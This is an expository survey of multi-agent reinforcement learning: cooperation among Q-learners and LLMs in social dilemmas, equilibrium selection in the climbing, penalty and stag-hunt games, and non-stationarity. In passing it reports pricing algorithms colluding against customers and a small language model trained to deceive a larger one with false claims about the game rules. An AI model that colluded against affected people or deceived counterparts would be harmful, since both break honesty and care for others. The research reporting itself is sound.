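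In the mid-1990s, most research on multiple reinforcement learners dealt with teams or zero-sum games. Sandholm and Crites (1995), in *On Multiagent Q-Learning in a Semi-Competitive Domain*, studied a setting between the two. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Q-learners that differed in how many past rounds they observed, whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network, and how long they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy, but had difficulty against another learner, because its adaptation made the environment non-stationary and nothing in its design encouraged cooperation. The agents that did best observed more past rounds, used tables and explored for longer.

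Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, set out the usual argument for why agents without memory of past rounds should be unable to cooperate. Once the agents have stopped changing, Q-learning has found each one's best response to the other, so they must have reached an equilibrium. The only equilibrium available to agents without memory is mutual defection. Earlier experiments with such agents had also ended in mutual defection.

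Waltman and Kaymak nevertheless proved that Q-learners without memory can settle on cooperation. Their proof assumes a learning rate of 1, so that each estimate equals the last payoff from that action, and Boltzmann exploration at a temperature close to zero. In the donation game above, when both agents are defecting, each values defection at 0 and cooperation at −1, its payoff when it last cooperated alone. They switch to cooperation only if both try it in the same round. When both are cooperating, each values cooperation at 4 and defection at 0, and cooperation breaks down if either tries defection. At a low temperature T, an agent chooses an action valued g below its best one with a probability of roughly e^(−g/T). Two defecting agents therefore try cooperation together with a probability of about e^(−2/T), which is far greater than the roughly e^(−4/T) probability that a given cooperating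 agent tries defection. As a result, the pair spends nearly all its time cooperating.

In general, the learners end up cooperating if the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice the loss from cooperating alone. In the donation game, this means the benefit must be more than three times the cost. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the same learners end up defecting. Waltman and Kaymak's experiments suggested that the result is fairly robust when the assumptions are relaxed.

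This kind of cooperation depends on the agents undervaluing defection. Defecting against a cooperating partner would earn 5, but each agent values defection at 0 because that is what it earned the last time it defected. Geng and colleagues describe a similar effect in single-round games. When exploration is rare and the initial estimates are high enough, learners can stay near a point where both actions seem equally good and cooperate most of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, this point exists only when the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 55%. Geng and colleagues attribute the effect to insufficient exploration, since defection is always the better action.

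Later studies used deep networks and games in which cooperating takes a sequence of moves. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) cites the work of Leibo and colleagues (2017) on sequential social dilemmas as one of the studies that observed cooperation between learning agents.

### How much the future has to count

Agents that remember the previous round can cooperate for better reasons. Geng and colleagues worked out when this happens for two Q-learners with separate tables. Before each round of the donation game, each agent observes which of four outcomes the last round had: both cooperated, both defected, only it cooperated, or only its partner did.

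Two cooperative policies can be stable in this setting. Under "grim trigger", an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", also called Pavlov, it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

The condition for win-stay, lose-shift follows from comparing two rounds. If both agents keep cooperating, each earns b − c now and b − c in the next round. An agent that defects once earns b now. In the next round both agents defect because their last actions differed, so it earns 0. After that, both cooperate again. Defecting therefore gains c now and loses b − c one round later, which makes cooperation the better choice if

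γ > c / (b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor γ must exceed 0.25. Grim trigger needs only γ > c/b, or 0.2, because its punishment never ends. This also makes it fragile, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation for good. Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger becomes unstable when exploration is rare and the agents value the future highly. Tit-for-tat isn't stable. The best response to it is either always to cooperate or always to defect, so a learner facing tit-for-tat has no reason to adopt it.

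Geng and colleagues then ran 100 simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, starting from estimates that made defection the preferred action in every situation. The agents moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting is also an equilibrium in this game, so the agents needed chance variation in the rounds they learned from to leave it. In a related game, agents escaped sooner when they learned from smaller batches of experience. The simulations used a discount factor of 0.999, far above the threshold of 0.25, so they don't show how reliably learners cooperate when the discount factor is just above the threshold.

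Agents can also learn to cooperate without observing each other's actions if selfish behaviour damages something they share. In another of Geng's games, the benefit of cooperation is 5 while the environment is in good condition and 2 once it has deteriorated. Any defection causes deterioration, and a round of mutual cooperation repairs it. A defector gains 1 now by not cooperating but loses 3 in the next round, so unconditional cooperation is stable if γ exceeds 1/3. In larger groups, each agent has less influence on the shared environment. Geng and colleagues also simulated a group version of this game, for which their formula gives a maximum group size for cooperation of four agents.

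### Two copies that change together

Bertrand and colleagues proved a stronger result for self-play in which both players use the same Q-table. Their agents also remember one round. Under some conditions on the initial estimates, the agents start by always defecting, and without exploration they are certain to reach win-stay, lose-shift. With a little exploration and a small learning rate, they still learn to cooperate with high probability.

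For example, suppose that in the donation game with a discount factor of 0.6, the table lists a value of 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating after mutual defection, and 8 for defecting and 6 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. The agents defect at first and receive 0 each time, so the estimate of 3 falls towards 0. When it drops below 2, both agents switch to cooperation in the same round. After mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher estimate, so they defect in the next round and then alternate between cooperating and defecting. As they alternate, the estimate of 8 falls towards 3.75. Once it drops below 6, they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and from then on they earn 4 in every round.

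The high initial estimates have the same effect here as they did for Sekaran and Sen's block pushers. The shared table matters just as much, because without exploration the two copies always do the same thing. Neither ever experiences the payoff of 5 for defecting alone, so they effectively choose between 4 and 0.

Agents that explore must do so rarely to learn to cooperate. In 100 runs for each setting, Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation at an exploration rate of 20%, and more cooperation at lower exploration rates and with smaller learning rates. A deep Q-network also reached win-stay, lose-shift in self-play after initial training against a random opponent. The proof does not cover learners with separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which such learners cooperate most of the time, although they keep switching between strategies.

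Cooperation between learners isn't always welcome. Bertrand and colleagues were interested in pricing algorithms, where cooperation means competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

### Training against varied partners

Changing the partners instead of the rewards can also change the outcome. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games of 100 rounds with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each agent was a small recurrent network whose memory could span the whole game. It played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round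 and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues used A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that each agent applied independently, and a method they introduced, which trains a network to predict the course of the game and uses the predictions to choose better actions. With both methods, agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection without the fixed strategies, or if they met the fixed strategies but received a description of their partner at the start of each game. The graphs for all these comparisons cover ten training runs.

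Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps and tested each one by training agents separately. An agent that meets many unknown partners has to learn to infer how its current partner behaves and adapt during the game. This adaptability makes it open to extortion, because a partner can make cooperation the agent's best response while taking the larger share. New agents trained against a frozen, adaptable one did learn to extort it. With A2C, the extorting agent averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 an agent gets from mutual cooperation. When two extorting agents then trained together, they pushed each other into cooperating more.

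This explains why labels ruined the effect. An agent that knows from the start that it faces another learner can defect against it, and doesn't need to adapt in a way the other learner could influence.

The result is promising because the agents don't need to know how their partners learn. It is less reliable for A2C, the standard method, than for the new one. In some runs of the final step, some pairs of A2C agents began cooperating but later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues also searched for good training settings in each A2C experiment and reported the best. When they removed the fixed strategies from the new method, they also replaced the games used for initial training with random play, so the comparison changed two things at once.

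The payoffs in this experiment were also less favorable to cooperation than those of Geng and colleagues. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, win-stay, lose-shift could not have been stable, because it would have needed a discount factor above 1. The agents cooperated anyway, which suggests that the longer memory and the varied partners made a difference.

### Language models in social dilemmas

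Large language models learn from human writing and are then trained to be helpful, so they might be expected to cooperate more in a social dilemma than a blank Q-table. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this tendency survives reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in self-play. Each player's reward was its own payoff. They used a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game with others played from the same starting conditions.

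In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Each player got a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. All the models cooperated some of the time at first, but drifted towards constant defection during training.

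They shared their weights with their partner, like the Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues, but this did not keep them from defecting. This is probably because the two players sample their moves separately, so one can defect while the other cooperates, and training then reinforces the move that earned 5. The payoffs were also less favourable to cooperation. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects once earns 5 and then 1, while one that keeps cooperating earns 3 and then 3. The immediate gain of 2 equals the later loss of 2, so defecting gives a higher return for any discount factor below 1.

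Piche and colleagues also designed a game with conversation, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each states how many coins it wants. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. A pair that always gives all the coins to the player who values them more earns 100 per round, or 50 each on average. If both always demand all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

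Models trained on their own payoffs learned to tell each other the truth about their hands and then demand all the coins. Piche and colleagues trained a second group on the sum of both players' payoffs, and a third with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average rewards per round for agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, over eight training runs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
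|---|---|---|
| Own payoff with own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed payoff with summed payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed payoff with own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Summing the payoffs worked almost perfectly when both agents had trained that way. Against a selfish partner, however, these agents earned less than selfish agents earn with each other. They had learned to give up coins whenever the other player valued them more, and had never trained with a partner who took advantage of this. A summed reward therefore suits agents that will work only with one another, but is risky for an agent that will deal with outsiders.

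Larger models were vulnerable too. Piche and colleagues trained the small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to take most of the value, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim.

Advantage Alignment is meant to produce agents that cooperate without being exploited. It adds a term to the learning rule that reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly. The resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat, and a selfish learner trained against one of them, held fixed, ended up cooperating with it. The method needs the partner's rewards during training, so these agents are not independent learners in the strict sense. It also failed in two of the eight coin game runs, which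 ended in greedy play.

Piche and colleagues had their Advantage Alignment agents play about half their training games against older versions of themselves. When they removed the extra term but kept the older versions, every run became greedy again. If a model is drifting towards greed, its older versions are drifting the same way. Weis and colleagues succeeded with a more varied set of partners, strategies drawn at random that included some that reward cooperation and punish defection.

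## Predicting which outcome the learners reach in a small game

Agents that receive the same reward have nothing to gain by exploiting each other, but they can still settle on a joint action that gives them all a lower reward than another would. If the game is small enough to write out as a table, a designer can often work out in advance which joint action independent learners will reach. The climbing game and the penalty game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, show how.

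### The climbing game

Each agent chooses between three actions, and both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise, (a, a) and (b, b). The joint action (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b.

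At the start of training both agents act almost at random, so an independent learner's estimate for an action approaches the average of that action's row or column. For agent 1, the row averages are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. For agent 2, the column averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore start out preferring c. Action a can lead to the best outcome in the game, but its average is low because one of its three cells has a reward of −30.

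What happens next depends on how much the agents explore. Suppose they use the epsilon-greedy rule, with a random choice among all three actions. A partner that prefers c then plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and plays a and b with probability ε/3 each. Agent 1 can expect

b: 6 − 35ε/3

c: 5 − 10ε/3

so b becomes the better choice once ε drops below 0.12. Above that level, the partner's random choices of a make b too costly. After agent 1 has moved to b, agent 2 can expect 7 − 44ε/3 from b and 6 − 7ε/3 from c. It follows agent 1 to b once ε drops below 3/37, or about 0.081. Between the two thresholds the agents play (b, c) and earn 6 whenever neither explores.

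Claus and Boutilier's simulations followed the same route. They used Boltzmann exploration, starting at a temperature of 10,000, which makes the first choices nearly random. The agents began at (c, c), one moved to b, the other followed, and they stayed at (b, b).

To move on to (a, a), both agents would have to change their play substantially at the same time. Suppose agent 2 plays a with probability q and b otherwise. Agent 1 then earns an average of 41q − 30 from a and 0 from c, so a is worth playing only if agent 2 plays it more than 30/41 (about 73%) of the time. The threshold for agent 2 is higher, about 77%, because c earns agent 2 6 whenever agent 1 plays b. At ε = 0.08, a partner whose highest-valued action is b plays a less than 3% of the time.

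Yet (a, a) is very stable once the agents are there. Agent 2 keeps playing a until ε exceeds 11/21 (about 0.52), and agent 1 until ε exceeds 11/19 (about 0.58), so two agents that started at (a, a) could pick at random half the time and still prefer a. The learners miss this best outcome only because learning from random play takes them to a different one.

These thresholds assume that each agent's estimates keep up with its partner's current behaviour. With a low learning rate the agents switch later, and chance can make a run depart from the prediction. Matignon and colleagues tuned the cooling schedule of independent Q-learners for this game, but the learners reached (a, a) in only 16% of 500 trials.

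The trap depends on the agents exploring separately. Two copies of one policy that always took the same action, even when exploring, would receive only the rewards 11, 7 and 5, and would choose a. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version that swaps the agents' roles and renames the actions so that the best joint action is (C, A), which such copies can never play.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

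Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem about where learners end up in repeated common-payoff games. It covers both independent learners and joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions, and it has four conditions:

- The learning rate falls over time, but slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n for the nth update satisfies this.
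- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- Each agent always has some chance of choosing any of its actions.
- The probability that an agent takes an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best falls to zero.

Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1. The first two conditions come from single-agent Q-learning. The third keeps the agents' exploration from becoming strictly correlated, and the fourth ensures that they eventually act on what they have learned. An agent that keeps exploring at a constant rate does not meet the fourth condition. Tampuu and colleagues, for example, stopped lowering ε at 5%.

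Claus and Boutilier explain the result informally. Leaving an equilibrium generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as exploration declines. If the agents are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them has a better reply and will find it by trying other actions while its partner keeps playing the same one. In a common-payoff game, each switch to a better reply raises the reward for both agents, so they cannot cycle and must eventually stop at an equilibrium. In the climbing game, their reward rises from 5 to 6 to 7.

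None of the four conditions concerns the size of the reward at the equilibrium. The reward does not rise if only one agent switches away from (b, b), so the theorem holds there as it does at (a, a).

Claus and Boutilier doubted that the guarantee would be much practical use in complicated games. Agents settle because they explore less over time, but this also makes them slow to leave a joint action that is not an equilibrium. Each step towards an equilibrium can take longer than the one before, and because the learning rate is also falling, the agents need more experience to correct their early estimates.

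Observing the partner's actions does not solve this. Claus and Boutilier attribute the small advantage of joint-action learners in the matching game to larger gaps between their estimates, which make Boltzmann exploration choose the better action more often. In the climbing game, these learners' past observations can even hinder them. When agent 1 moves from c to b, agent 2 has already counted hundreds of rounds of c, so it must see b many times before it expects b. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier had some success with agents that counted only recent rounds.

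### Relative overgeneralisation and shadowed equilibria

The tendency to prefer an action because it does well on average against a partner's varied actions, even though another does better with the right partner action, is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the term to Wiegand's 2004 work on evolutionary algorithms that evolve the parts of a solution separately. They illustrate it with a game that has no penalties at all:

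| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

With a random partner, action a earns 3.33 on average, b earns 3.67 and c earns 4.33. Learners that rely on these averages tend to end up at (c, c) and earn 7 instead of 10. A learner that judged each action by the highest reward it had ever earned would choose a, and several learning rules use this idea to avoid settling on (c, c).

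A related term, the shadowed equilibrium, concerns the worst case instead of the average. Matignon and colleagues say that a joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the lowest payoff after one agent deviates is lower at the equilibrium than at that policy. In the climbing game, a single deviation from (a, a) or (b, b) can give the agents a payoff of −30, while the lowest payoff after a single deviation from (c, c) is 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

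*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) describes relative overgeneralisation as the result of a shadowed equilibrium. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. In Wei and Luke's game, the worst single deviation yields 0 from both (a, a) and (c, c), so (c, c) does not shadow (a, a), yet c still has a higher average payoff than a. Computing the average payoffs is therefore a better way to predict what a learner will do than checking for a shadowed equilibrium.

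Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. To see why for two agents, suppose each has only two actions. The better equilibrium gives a reward of A, the worse one gives B, and the two mismatches give x and y. Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers the worse equilibrium's action only if A + x < y + B, and agent 2 only if A + y < x + B. Adding the two inequalities gives A < B, which is false, so at least one agent does not favour the worse equilibrium.

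Three agents with only two actions each can get stuck at an outcome worse than the best one. Suppose three robots each decide whether to lift a heavy crate. The team receives 10 if all three lift, −30 if only two do, 5 if one does and 6 if none does. When a robot's partners each lift with probability one half, lifting averages −11.25 and not lifting averages −3.5. If no robot lifts, none gains by lifting alone, so the team can get stuck at 6.

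In tasks with several steps, a learner may also avoid an early action because of what could go wrong later. Matignon and colleagues tested a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe route, worth 7, and a route on which both agents must then match their actions to reach the best outcome. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learners reached the best outcome in all 200 trials. With a penalty of 100, they reached it in 6% of the trials and took the safe route in the rest. These agents explored at a constant rate of 5%, so even a pair that had learned to match would occasionally have failed to do so and received the penalty.

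Policy-gradient methods have the same weakness. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) shows that an independent learner's update for an action is proportional to the action's value averaged over the other agents' current policies. If that average is higher for the action belonging to the worse equilibrium, the updates push the policy towards that equilibrium. The paper uses games with continuous actions, in which the inferior outcome can be a broad, low hill and the best one a narrow peak that most of the partner's actions miss.

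### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier's other game has two equally good equilibria and a safe third one. The penalty k is zero or negative.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 0.67, so b, the safe action, looks best when k is below −8. With k = −100, a and c average −30. An agent at (b, b) then has no reason to leave, because a partner that prefers b but explores at rate ε makes a worth −30ε, which is never positive. This game also has no intermediate step like the one from c to b in the climbing game.

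Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials for each penalty k between 0 and −100 and found that agents became less likely to reach one of the good equilibria as the penalty grew. They plotted the results for joint-action learners and reported the same general pattern for independent learners. At k = −100, they considered convergence to (b, b) virtually certain.

Matignon and colleagues later showed that the outcome depends on how quickly exploration declines. They ran independent Q-learners for 3,000 rounds at k = −100 with Boltzmann exploration. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor after each round. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per factor.

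| Temperature factor per round | Trials ending at (a, a) or (c, c) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

The payoffs may explain why slow cooling works. If agent 2 plays a more often than c, even by 2 percentage points, then a is worth 2.2 more than c to agent 1, because the difference in value is 110 times the difference in frequency. Agent 1 then also favours a over c, which strengthens agent 2's preference. Both agents gradually abandon c, and because a is penalised only when the other agent plays c, a becomes worth more than b. This process needs time at moderate temperatures. A cooling factor of 0.9 takes the temperature from 100 to 10 in about 22 rounds, while a factor of 0.997 takes about 770. With a factor of 0.998, the temperature was still about 12 when training ended, which may be why those agents did worse.

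Lowering the exploration temperature slowly helps much less in the climbing game. A learner that plays a is penalized when its partner plays b, and b becomes more attractive as exploration declines.

Matignon and colleagues also extended the penalty game to larger teams. With fixed rewards and a well-chosen cooling schedule, independent learners found a best joint action in every trial with two to five agents. When the reward for the inferior outcome varied at random, they succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but only 6% with four and 10% with five. When they failed, they always coordinated on an inferior equilibrium.

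### Optimistic exploration

Joint-action learners in the penalty game know that (a, a) pays 10 even while they are playing (b, b) for 2. Claus and Boutilier proposed three exploration rules that make use of this knowledge. All three choose actions by Boltzmann exploration, but they replace the usual expected value with a more hopeful figure:

- **Optimistic Boltzmann** values an action at the reward it would bring with the best possible partner action.
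- **Weighted optimistic Boltzmann** multiplies that reward by the estimated probability that the partner will play the matching action.
- **The combined rule** takes a weighted average of the optimistic value and the usual expected value. Claus and Boutilier gave each a weight of one half.

They tested the rules with k = −10. The table shows each action's value under each rule for an agent that expects its partner to choose at random.

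| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual expected value | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted optimistic | 3.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Combined | 5 | 1.33 | 5 |

Agents using the usual expected values rated all three actions about equally, and sometimes reached an equilibrium worth 10 and sometimes the one worth 2. Optimistic Boltzmann did badly, averaging about 0. It values a and c at 10 each whatever the partner does, so each agent keeps choosing between them at random, and half the time they mismatch and lose 10.

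The other two rules take the partner's behaviour into account. If the partner begins to favour a, the value of a rises above that of c, and the agents can agree on a. Both rules led to a best equilibrium every time. The combined rule earned more during learning, probably because it also includes the penalty for a mismatch. If an agent expects its partner to play a 60% of the time and b and c 20% each, the combined rule values a at 7 and c at 3. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary and drew few formal conclusions from them.

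Independent learners can't use these rules because they don't know which partner action produced a reward. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for them, although later learning rules proved otherwise. They considered having an independent learner favour actions whose rewards vary widely, since the variation might come from another agent, but felt this went against the spirit of independent learning.

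### The stag hunt

Game theorists have studied the same choice between a good outcome and a safe one in the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who chooses a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

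If a hunter believes that the other will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p, which exceeds 3 when p is above 0.75. In general, the threshold is

(hare − lone stag) / (joint stag − lone stag)

where each term is the payoff for that outcome. If a lone stag hunter received 1 instead of 0, the threshold would be (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt above, hunting stag is payoff-dominant. In a symmetric two-player game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to pick either action. Hunting hare is risk-dominant whenever the threshold is above 0.5. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both criteria in 1988. For games that are not symmetric, they multiply the two players'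 losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare.

Independent learners that begin by exploring at random learn the risk-dominant action first, which is hunting hare in this stag hunt. Geng and colleagues give the conditions under which epsilon-greedy Q-learners playing copies of themselves switch actions. With two actions, an agent takes its less-preferred action with probability ε/2. Two stag hunters keep hunting stag as long as the probability that each does so, 1 − ε/2, is above 0.75, which means ε below 0.5. Two hare hunters would switch only if ε/2 exceeded 0.75, which is impossible because ε is at most 1. Learners that start at ε = 1 and reduce it therefore end up hunting hare, even though both would prefer the stag.

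The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, since a hare hunter gets 3 while a lone stag hunter gets 0. If the designer rewards both hunters with the sum of their payoffs, each receives 8 for a joint stag, 6 for two hares and 3 if they choose differently. The threshold falls to 3/8, and hunting stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The same holds for any common-payoff game with two agents, two actions and two equilibria of different value, because switching to either mismatch loses more reward from the better equilibrium than from the worse one. In cooperative games for two agents, safety and payoff can therefore conflict only if there is at least a third action, as in the climbing game.

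### Which equilibrium survives constant noise

Learners that never stop exploring occasionally leave any equilibrium they reach, so the question is where they spend most of their time in the long run. Game theorists answered it in the early 1990s for large populations whose members play each other repeatedly.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a population in which more successful strategies spread and members occasionally switch at random. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, a large population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one as random switches become rare. Peyton Young's adaptive-play model, published the same year, gives the same prediction for games of this size. Its players reply to a random sample of recent play and sometimes make mistakes.

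The reason is the number of mistakes needed to overturn each convention. In a stag-hunting population of 100, hunting hare becomes the better choice once about 25 members have switched by mistake. In a hare-hunting population, about 75 would have to switch to stag. If each member makes a mistake 1% of the time, 75 simultaneous mistakes are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely than 25.

Mailath and colleagues also found that if both actions have the same worst-case payoff, the population settles on the equilibrium that pays more. For instance, if a hare hunter also got nothing when the other player hunted stag, the threshold would be 3/7, and hunting stag would be risk-dominant.

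Garrido-Merchán calculated the long-run outcome for two agents in a stag hunt where the payoff is 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare and 1 for hunting stag alone. The agents use log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time uses the Boltzmann rule to choose its action again, based on the payoff each action would give against the partner's current action.

| Temperature | Time spent both hunting stag | Time spent both hunting hare |
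|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Log-linear learners with a common payoff spend time at each joint action in proportion to e^(u/T), where u is its reward and T is the temperature. In the climbing game at a temperature of 1, they would spend about 97% of their time in the long run at (a, a), the joint action with the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán's conclusion about independent learners with persistent exploration is therefore too broad for common-payoff games. He concludes that they select the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes instead of the one with the highest reward, and that more data or a larger network will not change this.

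Independent learners do worse in that game because they do not know what each action would earn against the partner's current action. They have to estimate it from past rewards, many of which came from rounds when the partner was exploring or still preferred a different action.

Even log-linear learners may take too long to reach their long-run outcome for it to matter in practice. To get from (b, b) to (a, a) in the climbing game, agent 2 can switch to c, agent 1 to a, and then agent 2 to a. The middle step lowers the reward from 6 to 0. At a temperature of 1, an agent in that position takes this step about 0.2% of the time, but at a temperature of 0.1 the probability is about 10⁻²⁶, so a training run would in practice never leave (b, b).

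*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) points to the problem of slow transitions in the literature on populations. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population from one equilibrium to another, though later work found shorter times when the population can move through a series of nearby states.

The same paper cites a more basic objection. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitably chosen error rates can make any of the stable states the long-run outcome. Suppose hare hunters make mistakes with a small probability μ and stag hunters with the far smaller probability μ⁴. Overturning the stag convention then takes about 25 mistakes, with a combined probability of μ¹⁰⁰. Overturning the hare convention takes 75, with a combined probability of μ⁷⁵, so the stag convention now lasts longer. A prediction based on risk dominance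 therefore depends on an assumption about how often agents explore in each situation.

Most training runs also reduce exploration until the agents settle, so the long-run results don't apply to them directly. Tracing the agents' path from the first random rounds, as was done for the climbing game, is a better way to predict the outcome of these runs.

### How much an inferior equilibrium can cost

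Garrido-Merchán proves that an inferior equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In the game used for the proof, two agents receive 0 if both play the first action, K if both play the second, and −P if they differ, where K and P are positive. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone lowers the payoff to −P. Their payoffs differ by K, which can be any positive number.

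The proof shows that such equilibria exist, but independent learners would probably avoid this one. With only two actions and a common payoff, risk dominance and payoff dominance agree, although Garrido-Merchán presents the game as a conflict between them. With K = 100 and P = 10, the second action is better whenever the partner plays it more than 1/12 of the time, and a randomly exploring partner plays it half the time.

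A third action can make the loss just as large for learners that do fall into the trap. In another of Garrido-Merchán's games, agents receive 10 if both play the first action, 6 if both play the second and 4 if both play the third. They lose 20 if one plays the first action and the other the second, and receive 0 for any other mismatch. Against a random partner the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so independent learners start with the third action and settle for 4. If the 10 rises to any larger number K and the loss of 20 rises to 2K, the first action averages −K/3 and the second even less, so the learners still settle for 4.

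## Checking whether training settles

Tracing the learners' path by hand, as for the climbing game, requires a known payoff table with only a few actions. In most training runs the designer has no such table and sees only a score that rises and then flattens. A flat score may mean that the agents have reached an equilibrium. But they may still be changing in ways that don't affect the score, or their learning rate may have fallen so low that they can no longer change.

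### What each learner's environment is made of

In a game with several states, suppose that one agent takes action a in state s while the others take the combination b. The game then pays R(s, a, b) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). An independent learner never observes b. If the others choose b with probability π(b | s), the learner in effect faces the reward and transition functions

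r(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) R(s, a, b)

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where both sums run over the others' combinations b. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call the result the agent's induced decision process.

The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning assumes that r and p stay fixed during training, so that each update moves the estimates, on average, towards one fixed set of values. But r and p both depend on π, which changes as the other agents learn, so the values the learner is approaching change too. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we cannot expect the estimates to converge, even with unlimited data.

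The change in p is easy to overlook. Suppose two robots must push a heavy door at the same time to open it. Opening it earns them 10 and ends the task. If the partner pushes 90% of the time, a robot's push opens the door with probability 0.9. If the partner's learning lowers that figure to 10%, the same push usually leaves the door shut. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of pushing until the door opens drops from about 9.9 to 5.3, even though the door itself hasn't changed.

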